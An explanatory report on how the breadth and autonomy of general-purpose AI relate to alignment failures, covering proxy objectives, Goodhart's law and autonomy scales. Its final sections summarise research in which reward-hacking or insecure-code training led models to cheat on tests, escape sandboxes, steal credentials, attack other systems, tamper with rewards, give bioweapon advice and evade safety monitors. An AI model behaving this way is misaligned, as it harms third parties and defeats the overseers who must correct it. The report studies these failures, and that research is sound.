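# How scope and autonomy of general-purpose AI affect value-alignment failures

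## What do scope, autonomy and value alignment mean?

General-purpose AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that can do many different kinds of task, including some their developers never planned for. Narrow AI systems, such as chess engines and spam filters, do one task or a small family of tasks. For most of the history of AI, nearly every working system was narrow, but that has changed quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, reports that almost a billion people use general-purpose systems.

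Many general-purpose AI systems now work as agents. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or code, often without anyone checking each step. As a result, both the scope and the autonomy of these systems have grown. Scope is the range of tasks, settings and people that a single system deals with. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving each step. Researchers and governments worry that growth in either makes a system more likely to depart from what people want, or makes the departure worse. This worry combines several claims, and some of them could be true while others are false.

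### Value alignment, misuse and lack of skill

Value alignment is the degree to which a system's behaviour serves the aims and values of the people it acts for and the people it affects. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and found that definitions were diverse and often shallow, and that some papers offered none. They propose treating value alignment as a continuing process between people and autonomous agents, because values are abstract and mean different things in different settings. This view has some merit, since a system that suits its users at release can stop suiting them when a hospital gives it a job its developers never anticipated. But this report defines value alignment as a degree because comparing two systems requires a quantity that can be higher or lower at a given moment.

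A separate difficulty is deciding whose aims count. A principal is a person or body on whose behalf a system acts, or whose interests it should respect, and one system can have several. A bank's chat assistant answers to its developer, the bank and the customer, who may want different things. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes alignment with instructions, intentions, preferences and values, and reserves the last for systems that can tell right from wrong. Suppose a manager tells an office agent to clear out the old customer files, meaning only the duplicates. If the agent deletes every file more than a year old, it follows the instruction but not the intention, and it may wrong the customers, whose interests the manager never mentioned.

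Misalignment is behaviour or a goal that departs from those aims. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) distinguish it from other causes of harm from AI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks.) A hacker who uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure is misusing it. An agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line, unaware that the line needed maintenance, has made a mistake. A system that gives its overseers confident answers that it has the information to recognise as wrong is misaligned. They add structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems with no single one at fault, and warn that real cases will mix these categories.

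Shah and colleagues count behavior as misalignment only when the system "knowingly" acts against its developer's intent, though they use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a learned, instinctive bias. A wider definition, which omits this condition, works better for comparisons with older narrow systems because it is hard to say what a trading program knows.

Dropping the condition makes value-alignment failures harder to distinguish from lack of skill. One rough test is to ask whether a more capable system would fix the problem. A more capable grid agent would have spotted the weak line, but a system that cheats on its tests may just get better at cheating as it becomes more capable. Many cases are hard to classify this way. For example, a coding agent that claims to have passed tests it never ran may have lost track of its work, or may have learned that such claims are well received.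 Statistics on AI failures often do not separate the two kinds of failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for instance, lists fabricated information and flawed code under "malfunctions", along with loss of control.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably serves human goals will also serve bad ones. They also argue that some approaches to alignment would, in principle, avoid this. Whether alignment conflicts with preventing misuse depends largely on whose interests count. The two conflict if alignment means obeying the user, but if it includes the interests of the people affected, a system that refuses to help an attacker is better aligned than one that complies.

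### How developers make a model

Training can introduce misalignment. In pretraining, developers feed a neural network enormous amounts of text, images and audio. The network consists of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights, and an algorithm changes the weights to reduce the network's errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

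Developers then refine the base model, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks and receives scores, and training strengthens whatever produced the high scores. Scores for conversation usually come from human judgements of which answers are better, while software can often check results in mathematics and programming.

Every such score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. A coding model that is rewarded when a program passes a set of tests can fix the program or tamper with the tests. Tampering with the tests is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (Tallam, 2025) calls this kind of behaviour specification gaming and describes reinforcement-learning agents that exploit loopholes instead of solving the task. Reward-seeking is a broader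 learned tendency to work out what will score well and aim for it across tasks. Whether a trick learned on one task turns into this tendency depends on generalisation, which is how behaviour learned in training carries over to situations not covered in training.

Developers also train many current models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps improve results on hard problems, and both people and monitors can inspect them. A monitor is a program, often another AI model, that reviews an agent's actions or written reasoning and raises an alarm if it finds a problem. Monitors are one part of oversight, the means by which people, or tools acting for them, notice, stop and correct what a system does. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, because a reward that depends only on the final answer does not reward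 an accurate record of the steps.

### Scope: tasks, settings and people

Researchers have studied the range of tasks more than any other part of scope. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen standard of performance. A chatbot that can attempt any task but does most of them badly is therefore general only by a low standard. Morris and colleagues sort systems into two classes, narrow and general, and leave open which tasks count and how many a general system must pass.

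In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate scope on a scale from 0 to 5. A system at level 0 can do nothing, while one at level 1 has a single speciality, such as one game. Level 2 covers a family of related tasks, level 3 several distinct domains, level 4 most human cognitive domains, and level 5 all of them.

The range of settings is a separate matter, because the stakes of the same task can vary greatly from one setting to another. For example, a student and a hospital ward may both use the same model to summarise documents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, environments where the system acts only through people, and physical environments, where its effects may be irreversible. They judge that an agent with a few weak actions in the physical world has as much potential impact as one with a wide set of actions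 that people must carry out for it. They also point out that the same underlying model can have a very different profile depending on where people deploy it and which tools they attach.

Scope also includes the range of people affected, which need not depend on the range of tasks. A spelling checker does one small thing and can do it for millions of people. One general-purpose model may now underlie many products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all rely on three families of model, GPT, Claude and Gemini. Counting the users of a single product can therefore understate how many people a flaw in its model would affect.

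### Autonomy and the role of the user

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of companies' own agents, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea machines. The levels of driving automation are a better-known descendant of that scale. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, each defined by what the user still has to do. They illustrate the levels with one agent that helps research and write a report on generative AI in the United States, keeping its model, tools and environment the same at every level.

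At level 1 the user is an operator. The user decides what to read and in what order, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a page on request or completes a line of code. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. For example, the user might keep the data analysis and give the agent the reading, but can take back any of the reading at any time.

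At level 3 the agent leads and the user is a consultant. The agent asks the user which strand of the literature deserves more attention or whether the references look reliable. The user can pause the work and request changes, but may not be able to take over. At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent shows its plan for information only, picks its own datasets, and stops when it needs a password or reaches a type of action that requires the user's approval. At level 5 the user is an observer who can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch.

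The job titles can mislead because they don't always refer to the human. In Morris and colleagues' autonomy scale, which runs from 0 to 5, they describe the AI, and "AI as a Consultant" contributes only when a person calls on it. In the scheme of Feng, McDonald and Zhang, the human is the consultant and the agent does most of the work. The "user" in that scheme may also be another AI agent, so even a low autonomy level does not guarantee that a person is involved.

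Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from what an agent is able to do. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a great deal if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. This distinction is useful because the word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that OpenAI's definition is based on doing tasks independently for someone, while Anthropic's is based on a language model directing its own process and use of tools. A system could fit one definition much better than the other.

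An approver who clicks "yes" without reading is in practice an observer, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang list this rubber-stamping among their open questions. A product's level therefore reflects how much user involvement its design allows, which may be more than actually occurs. Their proposed measurement also blurs their distinction between autonomy and capability. A tester would first run the agent without help, then add more help each round until the agent passes a threshold, and assign a level based on the help it needed. This procedure measures what the agent can do alone, which is close to capability.

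Among products on sale at the end of 2025, the AI Agent Index website places chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. It places agents that businesses configure themselves at levels 1 to 2 while someone is designing the workflow and at levels 3 to 5 once the workflow is running. Staufer and colleagues took such details from public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, and did not test how the agents behave.

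### Two axes, four systems

Scope and autonomy can vary separately. Morris and colleagues argue that advances in capability make higher levels of autonomy possible but don't determine which level people should use. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, generality, the complexity of the goals they can pursue, and efficacy (their power to affect their surroundings). AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both score 3 for autonomy, but AlphaGo scores 1 for generality and Claude scores 3. A Waymo self-driving car scores higher than the original GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT for autonomy, at 4 to 2, but lower for generality, at 2 to 3.

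These scores are two researchers' judgements of four systems they chose as illustrations. They show that scope and autonomy can vary separately, but not how often they do. In the market the two tend to rise together, partly because some general skills, such as knowing when to ask a person for help, make it practical to leave a system unsupervised. Staufer and colleagues included only agents with both a fair degree of autonomy and general-purpose ability in their index, so their sample cannot show the effect of either alone. A broad agent and a narrow program will usually also differ in the remaining two dimensions, the complexity of their goals and their power to act, and a difference in their failures may come from those.

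Four kinds of system mark out the corners of the picture.

| System | Tasks | Settings and people affected | Usual role of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | One | Laboratories; researchers directly, patients at a distance | Operator |
| Trading algorithm | One small family | Particular markets; its owner and other traders | Approver or observer |
| Chatbot | Many | Homes, schools, workplaces; possibly hundreds of millions of people | Operator or collaborator |
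| General office agent | Many | Any file, account or website its employer connects; staff, customers and outsiders | Consultant, approver or observer |

Some of these placements are open to dispute. Morris and colleagues class AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, as superhuman narrow AI. Yet they give protein folding as an example at their second-highest level of autonomy, presumably because the AI does the intellectually difficult part. The user's role would put it near the bottom, since a researcher picks the protein, runs the program and decides what to do with the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts the later AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose rather than narrow, because models of its kind adapt to related work such as predicting how proteins interact. Such a family of related tasks would score about 2 on Kasirzadeh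 and Gabriel's scale, well below a chatbot's score.

The trading algorithm can become more autonomous without any change to its forecasts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser program that only recommends trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars by itself. An owner who stops reviewing the recommendations and lets the program place orders has increased its autonomy without changing its scope.

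### Three meanings of "faster"

The claim that broad or autonomous systems fail faster than narrow ones can refer to onset, to spread or to detection lag.

Onset is the time from deployment to the first alignment failure. It depends on how soon a system encounters a situation that exposes a flaw and on how good the testing was before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often. A flaw that stays hidden in tests for that reason could surface on the first day of deployment, so an early onset may reflect inadequate testing as much as the system itself.

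Spread is how quickly a failure reaches many people once it exists, and scope affects it directly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel remark that putting an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users sharply raises its impact, even though the agent itself hasn't changed. At that size, even rare faults happen often. If one conversation in 100,000 goes wrong, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day produces 1,000 bad ones.

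Detection lag is the time a failure goes unnoticed, judged against the damage it does in that time. That damage is roughly the harm in each incident, times the number of incidents per hour, times the hours until somebody notices. An agent can delete a company's records in ninety seconds, so even checking the log within the hour would be too late to prevent the loss. A chatbot whose advice slightly favours its maker may take months to do comparable harm, but it may also go unnoticed for that long. Autonomy is particularly relevant to this measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says agents are riskier than other systems because people find it harder to step in before a failure causes harm.

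A system can do badly on one of these measures and well on another. A trading program that misreads a price feed might go wrong within minutes of launch but lose only its owner's money, and the loss might show up in the accounts that afternoon, though possibly too late to help the owner. A chatbot might behave well for a year, until an update introduces a flaw that reaches every user overnight and that none of them can recognise.

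## Why would an AI system with many uses be harder to align than one with a single use?

Developers can state a chess engine's aim exactly because the rules define checkmate, but no comparable definition of success exists for an assistant that drafts legal letters, tutors children and sorts a company's files. Most arguments that breadth makes alignment harder start from this difference, and many borrow from economics. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party hands work to another but cannot fully specify or observe it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared the instructions people give an AI system to a contract, which never covers every situation.

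### Objectives, information and principals

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) traces misalignment to three sources, which he calls axes. The objectives axis is the gap between a system's proxy and what its principals want, as when a video service measures viewing time instead of enjoyment.

The information axis covers what people cannot see or check, even when the objective is right. An agent may act unobserved, have traits that nobody could assess before giving it the job, or produce work that no outsider can verify. A firm that orders a translation into a language none of its staff can read has all three problems.

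The principals axis concerns disagreement among the people a system serves or affects. LaCroix includes developers, companies, regulators and users, as well as people who never chose to use the system. He expects the most serious misalignment when the people who run a system are not the ones affected by it.

LaCroix holds that a problem on any one axis can cause misalignment by itself. This claim is less convincing for the information axis than for the others, because ignorance about a system lets bad behaviour continue but doesn't cause it. The axes also interact. Collecting far more data may improve the objective but make the system harder to inspect, and consulting more people makes the objective harder to write.

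### The scaling hypothesis

LaCroix uses these axes to derive a "scaling hypothesis" that alignment gets harder as a model becomes more general, is deployed more widely and affects more diverse people. These three changes correspond roughly to the tasks, settings and people that make up scope. A more general model has to behave well in more situations, many of them unlike its training data. Wider deployment exposes it to laws and customs that its developers did not anticipate, and a more diverse public is more likely to want incompatible things. LaCroix describes the hypothesis as a structural claim about how the axes interact, not a formal theorem.

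LaCroix contrasts this with AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. He credits part of its success to having a narrow target that a formula can capture, and to few people having competing interests in the answer.

An AI system with a single task can still be misaligned, as predictive policing shows. These programs forecast where crime will occur to guide police patrols. Nobody can observe future crime, so the programs learn from past arrests, which reflect where police have been more than where crime happens. Police make more arrests in heavily policed districts, so the programs send more officers there, and the resulting arrests are added to the training data. Residents of these districts bear the consequences but have the least access to the model and the least power to correct it.

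The policing program is compatible with the scaling hypothesis, because it affects a large and divided public. But it weakens the argument that AlphaFold was easy to align because it is narrow. Both systems do one task, but only AlphaFold's answers can be checked, since a laboratory can measure a protein's shape and nobody can count the crimes that police never recorded. AlphaFold may have been easy to align because its answers are checkable. If so, a general system working on computer-verified mathematics might share much of the advantage. LaCroix does not compare narrow and broad systems on equally checkable tasks, which would be a fairer test.

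LaCroix's own view of measurement makes it harder to test whether alignment gets more difficult as systems become more general. He argues that for complex objectives nobody can measure the degree of misalignment, even in principle, because a reliable measure of the gap between proxy and goal would already be a better proxy. If he is right, nobody could plot alignment against generality. Researchers could still test a weaker version of the hypothesis by counting particular failures, such as false claims of having finished a job, and comparing their rates across systems.

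### Proxies that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) mathematically model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy objective includes only some of them. Their example is a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention and screen space are limited, increasing one attribute eventually reduces another. When the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, overall value rises at first, levels off and then falls as optimisation reduces diversity and well-being. The same eventually happens when the proxy counts any other pair of attributes.

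A simpler version shows how the loss grows with the number of things that matter. Suppose a system divides a budget of 1 among n things, and the value of each is the square root of what it receives, so each extra bit adds less than the one before. The best plan gives each thing 1/n, for a total value of n × √(1/n) = √n. A system whose proxy counts only two of the things gives each of them half and the rest nothing, for a total of 2 × √(1/2) = √2. That is √(2/n) of the attainable value, so the loss is 18% when n is 3 and 55% when n is 10.

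Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove something more general. They assume that:

- people always prefer more of every attribute;
- limited resources force trade-offs;
- the proxy rises with each attribute it counts, but ignores at least one;
- the robot keeps optimising for as long as the proxy can improve.

If the process converges, every ignored attribute ends at its lowest possible level, just as the ignored things in the example receive nothing. A further theorem shows that the outcome falls below any given level of value if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and if an ignored attribute can sink low enough. The square-root example cannot show this, because no share of the budget can drop below zero.

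One NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) complained that the paper relied heavily on its "more is always better" assumption without explaining it enough. Another rejected the set-up because it presupposed an AI able to do arbitrary tasks, which did not then exist. That objection is now outdated because general-purpose agents exist, but the theorem doesn't depend on them. It needs only one attribute that people value to be missing from the AI's objective, so it covers a video recommender as well as an office agent. Breadth matters because a system with many uses affects more of the things people value and has more ways to trade one for another.

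A proxy can also go wrong even when it omits nothing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that rewards the real goal but also gives a small reward for an intermediate step. In its main example, reaching the goal earns a large reward but then sends the system elsewhere for a very long time, so staying at the intermediate step gives the best average score. Similarly, a tutoring program that receives a small reward for every practice exercise could keep a pupil practising and never move on to the exam.

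Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding every unmentioned attribute at its present level, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that this is often undesirable. For example, if the proxy does not mention the height of a growing tree, a robot has to keep cutting the tree back.

They also suggest revising the proxy often. At regular intervals, a person looks at the state of the world and directs the robot to whatever now matters most at the margin, which in the square-root example means the things with the smallest shares. They guarantee improvement only if the robot wastes nothing, leaves the person free to change the proxy, and changes the world little between checks. Autonomy threatens the last condition, because an agent that runs for a long time without a check is optimising a fixed proxy, like the robot in the theorem.

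The same reviewer objected that the person would need to know their true values to choose each new proxy, and could then give the robot those values instead. This is a fair criticism of the proof, but in practice people can often recognize a problem when it occurs even if they could not have listed it in advance.

### Can checking keep pace with breadth?

The square-root example exaggerates the effect of breadth because its proxy counts only two things however large n gets. If the proxy counts k things, the system keeps √(k/n) of the value, so with a proxy that covers half of what matters, it loses 29% whether n is 4 or 400. In this model, breadth increases the loss only if the proxy covers a smaller share of what matters as n grows.

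Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that measurement falls behind as a model gets more tools. Each tool adds at least one aspect of quality to check, such as whether the agent used it correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the output of one was suitable for the other. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 aspects and 100 tools give at least 5,050. Developers who run five checks per tool would cover at most 91% of the aspects with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage tends to zero as the number of tools grows, if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of that number.

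The proof assumes that the same fraction of tool pairs interact no matter how many tools there are, which may overestimate the interactions in a large and varied collection. It also assumes that every aspect needs its own share of the evaluation budget. A general-purpose model that grades other models' work might judge combinations nobody had planned for, but its own errors would affect the scores.

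Wang and Huang's further claim that reward hacking becomes more severe without limit does not follow from falling coverage. In their model, a system can have partly absorbed its principal's aims and so give some weight even to things nobody checks. The table applies this to the square-root example. In the last column, each unchecked thing has half the weight of a checked one.

| Things people value | Loss if the proxy counts two | Loss if the proxy counts half | Loss if the proxy counts two and the system gives the rest half weight |
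|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 29% | 5% |
| 10 | 55% | 29% | 5% |
| 100 | 86% | 29% | 1% |

With 100 things, the two favoured ones take only a small part of the budget, and the system divides the rest evenly. The effect of breadth therefore depends heavily on whether training teaches a model to share people's aims or only to score well.

A broad model may be better than a narrow one at distinguishing a proxy from the task it stands for. LaCroix writes that a model cannot make this distinction, which is true of a program that ranks videos by clicks but doubtful for a language model, whose training text includes many discussions of schools that teach to the test and companies that chase quarterly targets. A broad model told to clear out old customer files can use what it has learned about tax records and office life to guess that only the duplicates should go, which a file-deletion script cannot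 do.

The same ability can also help a system that aims at approval. Wang and Huang give the example of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. If raters struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one, training will put too much weight on pleasing them, and a model that understands people well will be better at doing so. There is no mathematical way to settle which effect is larger, though experiments on how traits spread between tasks give some evidence.

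### Goodhart's law and the case for a limit

Goodhart's law is the adage "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which others derived from a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the damage depends on the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal, particularly on its tail, or how often it takes extreme values. Human height has a light tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as average, while wealth has a heavy one. If errors in a score have a heavy tail, the very highest scores may come more from huge errors than from real quality. Pushing the score further is useless for the goal in the weak form of the law and harmful in the strong form.

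Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) add a benign form of Goodhart's law in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, selecting for higher scores keeps improving the goal, even though the score gradually stops distinguishing among the best options. If the goal and error are independent and the goal has twice the error's variance, the goal eventually rises by about two units for every three units of score.

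Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use these results to argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training never produces a model that perfectly meets its objective, because the network is finite, the data are only a sample and the algorithm finds an approximate solution.
2. The objective never fully captures what the developers want.
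3. Under strong optimisation, the harmful form of Goodhart's law is therefore a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI.
4. Nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.
5. Past that point, agents would tend to resist correction, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal.

They conclude that developers should stop optimisation early or restrict what the model is able to represent.

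Narrow AI systems also have imperfect training and imperfect objectives. Every image classifier gets some pictures wrong, and in a standard illustration of Goodhart's law, which Maier and colleagues repeat, a program in a boat-racing game circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race. The case against general-purpose AI in particular depends on the claim that its errors probably have heavy tails. Maier and colleagues reason that the error can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves out. But having many dimensions does not by itself produce a heavy tail, because the sum of many small, independent errors tends towards a light-tailed bell curve. A heavy tail usually requires a few errors that can become enormous, or many that move together. Powerful agents may meet that condition, since deleting one database can do more harm than a thousand good reports do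 good, but the argument needs evidence that they do.

However, the available measurements are consistent with light-tailed error, meaning that extreme errors are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reports this result for reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training. The paper also warns that future sources of reward could differ, because heavy tails are common in many real-world applications.

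The outcome also depends on where large errors occur, not only on how thick the error's tail is. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, so the goal falls to its minimum as the score rises, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. They proved this for one particular pair of distributions, and they call for studies of the tails that occur in real applications.

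The proposed limit is also difficult to apply if nobody can locate the breaking point, because nobody then knows how early to stop. The repeated revision that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose does not depend on knowing that point beforehand, but people must still notice when things have started to get worse.

### Whose values count

Even with better proxies and better checks, the people an AI system serves would still disagree about what it should do. LaCroix argues that as the number of people grows, they have fewer preferences in common, until they share only ideas such as justice and welfare, which are too abstract to train on. Common training methods aim instead at people's average preferences, which erases minority views. For example, parents who ask a chatbot how strict to be with a teenager hold incompatible views. With more training data, developers could measure that disagreement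 more precisely, but they couldn't resolve it.

A general model can give different users different answers, which a system with one fixed output cannot do. This works when each person's choice is their own business, but not when a landlord and a tenant want opposite things from the same letter.

Alignment research has mostly not addressed this question. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They found that 79% did not define values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% did not identify a particular group whose values the system should follow. The figure for preferences is partly a result of the sampling, because Smart and colleagues gathered papers that cited four well-known works, all closely tied to training on human feedback.

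*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closest to stating the scaling hypothesis mathematically. It proves a lower bound on the information that people and AI systems must exchange, in the worst case, to approximately agree about a set of tasks. The bound grows in proportion to the number of tasks and to the square of the number of participants, so it is more than 100,000 times larger for 1,000 tasks and 100 participants than for 10 tasks and 3 participants. Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small set of values and concentrating oversight on the situations where safety matters most.

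The usual case may be much easier than the worst case because real tasks overlap. Honesty in a legal letter is much the same as honesty in a maths lesson, so progress on one can carry over to the other. But the model is too optimistic about agreement. Its participants begin with different beliefs and information but share a single scoring rule for each task. People who want different things could exchange messages forever without agreeing.

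One reply is that they only need to agree on a fair procedure for deciding. LaCroix accepts that this could ease conflicts over authority, but points out that the resulting proxy may still be faulty, that people may be unable to check the system, and that powerful groups will have more influence over the procedure. He concludes that alignment is a matter of continuing governance, in which institutions decide whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

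This part of the difficulty depends more on how many people a system affects, and how much they differ, than on how many tasks it performs. A police force that adopts a single-task forecasting program faces all of it, while a novelist who uses a general-purpose model to edit her own drafts faces almost none.

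## Does misbehaviour learned on one task spread to others?

If a firm uses separate programs for translation, invoices and scheduling, a fault in one can leave the other two unaffected. A general-purpose model does all three jobs with the same weights, so training that changes those weights to improve its invoices may also change its translations. Developers rely on this transfer, which lets a model apply what it learned from novels to a business letter, but misbehaviour can spread between tasks in the same way.

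How far a misbehaviour spreads depends partly on what produces it inside the network. The post *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes high-level features between a model's input and the lower-level features that determine each word. It calls these high-level features motivations, without implying that models feel anything. Suppose one of them is active whenever a model imitates somebody cutting corners. If a shortcut on an invoice receives a high score, training may strengthen that feature along with the shortcut, making the model more likely to cut corners in a translation too.

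Developers don't directly choose which features training strengthens. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. The coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level, so both habits scored equally well in training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) compared agents trained on more than 100 different sequences of tasks in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drove what carried over.

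### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues showed that teaching a language model one narrow fault can change its behaviour on a wide range of other tasks, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, summarises the experiment. Betley and colleagues took models that already had safety training and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on a small, specialised dataset, in this case one where the assistant's answers contained code with security vulnerabilities. The models went on to write insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

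Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so further training on programming is not enough by itself. Fine-tuning on insecure code that the dataset presented as educational did not produce it either, so the vulnerable code is also not enough. The effect seems to depend on what an answer implies about the assistant giving it. An assistant that gives a flawed program to an unsuspecting customer is harming them, but giving the same program to a computer security teacher is legitimate help.

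*Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* develops this explanation. On this account, the model treats the training examples as evidence about what sort of character it is supposed to play, and then plays that character on other subjects. The main alternative is that narrow fine-tuning weakens the effects of earlier safety training. The educational control counts against the idea that training on any bad code does this, but it doesn't rule out that examples which conflict with the safety training do.

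The experiment shows that this kind of spread is possible, but not how often it happens in practice, because no developer would deliberately train a commercial assistant on a dataset full of sabotage. According to the post on role inference, Taylor and colleagues (2025) used milder material, fine-tuning models on examples of reward hacking in harmless tasks such as poetry and simple coding. The models went on to produce fantasies about establishing dictatorships and to encourage harmful actions. But people had assembled these examples for the experiment, whereas a model in ordinary reinforcement learning finds its own ways to cheat.

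### When reinforcement learning rewards cheating

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to that case in November 2025, using the kind of reinforcement learning that produces commercial models. They first told the model about the cheats through invented documents or prompts, so it did not find them unaided. Højmark and colleagues cite this work as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. They suggest that the model comes to treat approval from its grader, the automated process that scores its work, as a goal distinct from doing the task.

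One remedy is inoculation prompting. The developer adds words to the training prompt that acknowledge the cheating, so a model that cheats is no longer defying what people asked of it. This resembles the educational framing in the insecure-code experiment. According to *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, inoculation prompting can stop misbehaviour from spreading to other tasks. But Højmark and colleagues call it a partial remedy, citing a 2026 paper by Dubiński and colleagues which found that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers. A model might then behave well in most conversations but badly in those that resemble its training.

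Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, carried out a larger test at Anthropic. They trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew it could cheat on. (An environment is a training task together with its scoring.) The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat and went much further in simulated tests:

- It broke out of its sandbox, the closed-off area where it was supposed to work, and stole login credentials.
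- It attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key, even after describing those systems as real.
- It was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader.
- It tried repeatedly to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task.

One simulation was based on an incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had reported earlier in the year. The starting checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before it learned to cheat, never carried out an unauthorised attack. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible contributor to recent incidents.

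They chose the environments for their loopholes, and regard the result as a stand-in for what might happen if a developer made little effort to prevent cheating. A normal training run should contain fewer loopholes. Comparing the model with its starting checkpoint also can't separate the effect of cheating from the effect of extensive extra reinforcement learning. Comparing it with a model trained for equally long on the same 80 environments, with the loopholes closed, would separate the two.

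Hacker-Opus also differed from the insecure-code models in that it appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader and no high-scoring way to misbehave. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or pursued reward beyond the task. Its willingness to do almost anything for a high score had spread to other tasks, but this is narrower than the general malice of the insecure-code models.

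That is only partly reassuring. Qi and colleagues say that ordinary behavioural tests of alignment would hardly have revealed the problem. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that the main near-term danger from such systems is that they try to perform well only in ways that somebody can check. For instance, a system asked for a literature review might produce one with a tidy structure and working references without having read the hard papers.

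The ability to cheat can also spread further than the inclination to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tested two open models on 13 types of exploit absent from their fine-tuning. When the prompt told them to look for exploits, both Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. Testing only their ability to find exploits would have made the two models look equally dangerous.

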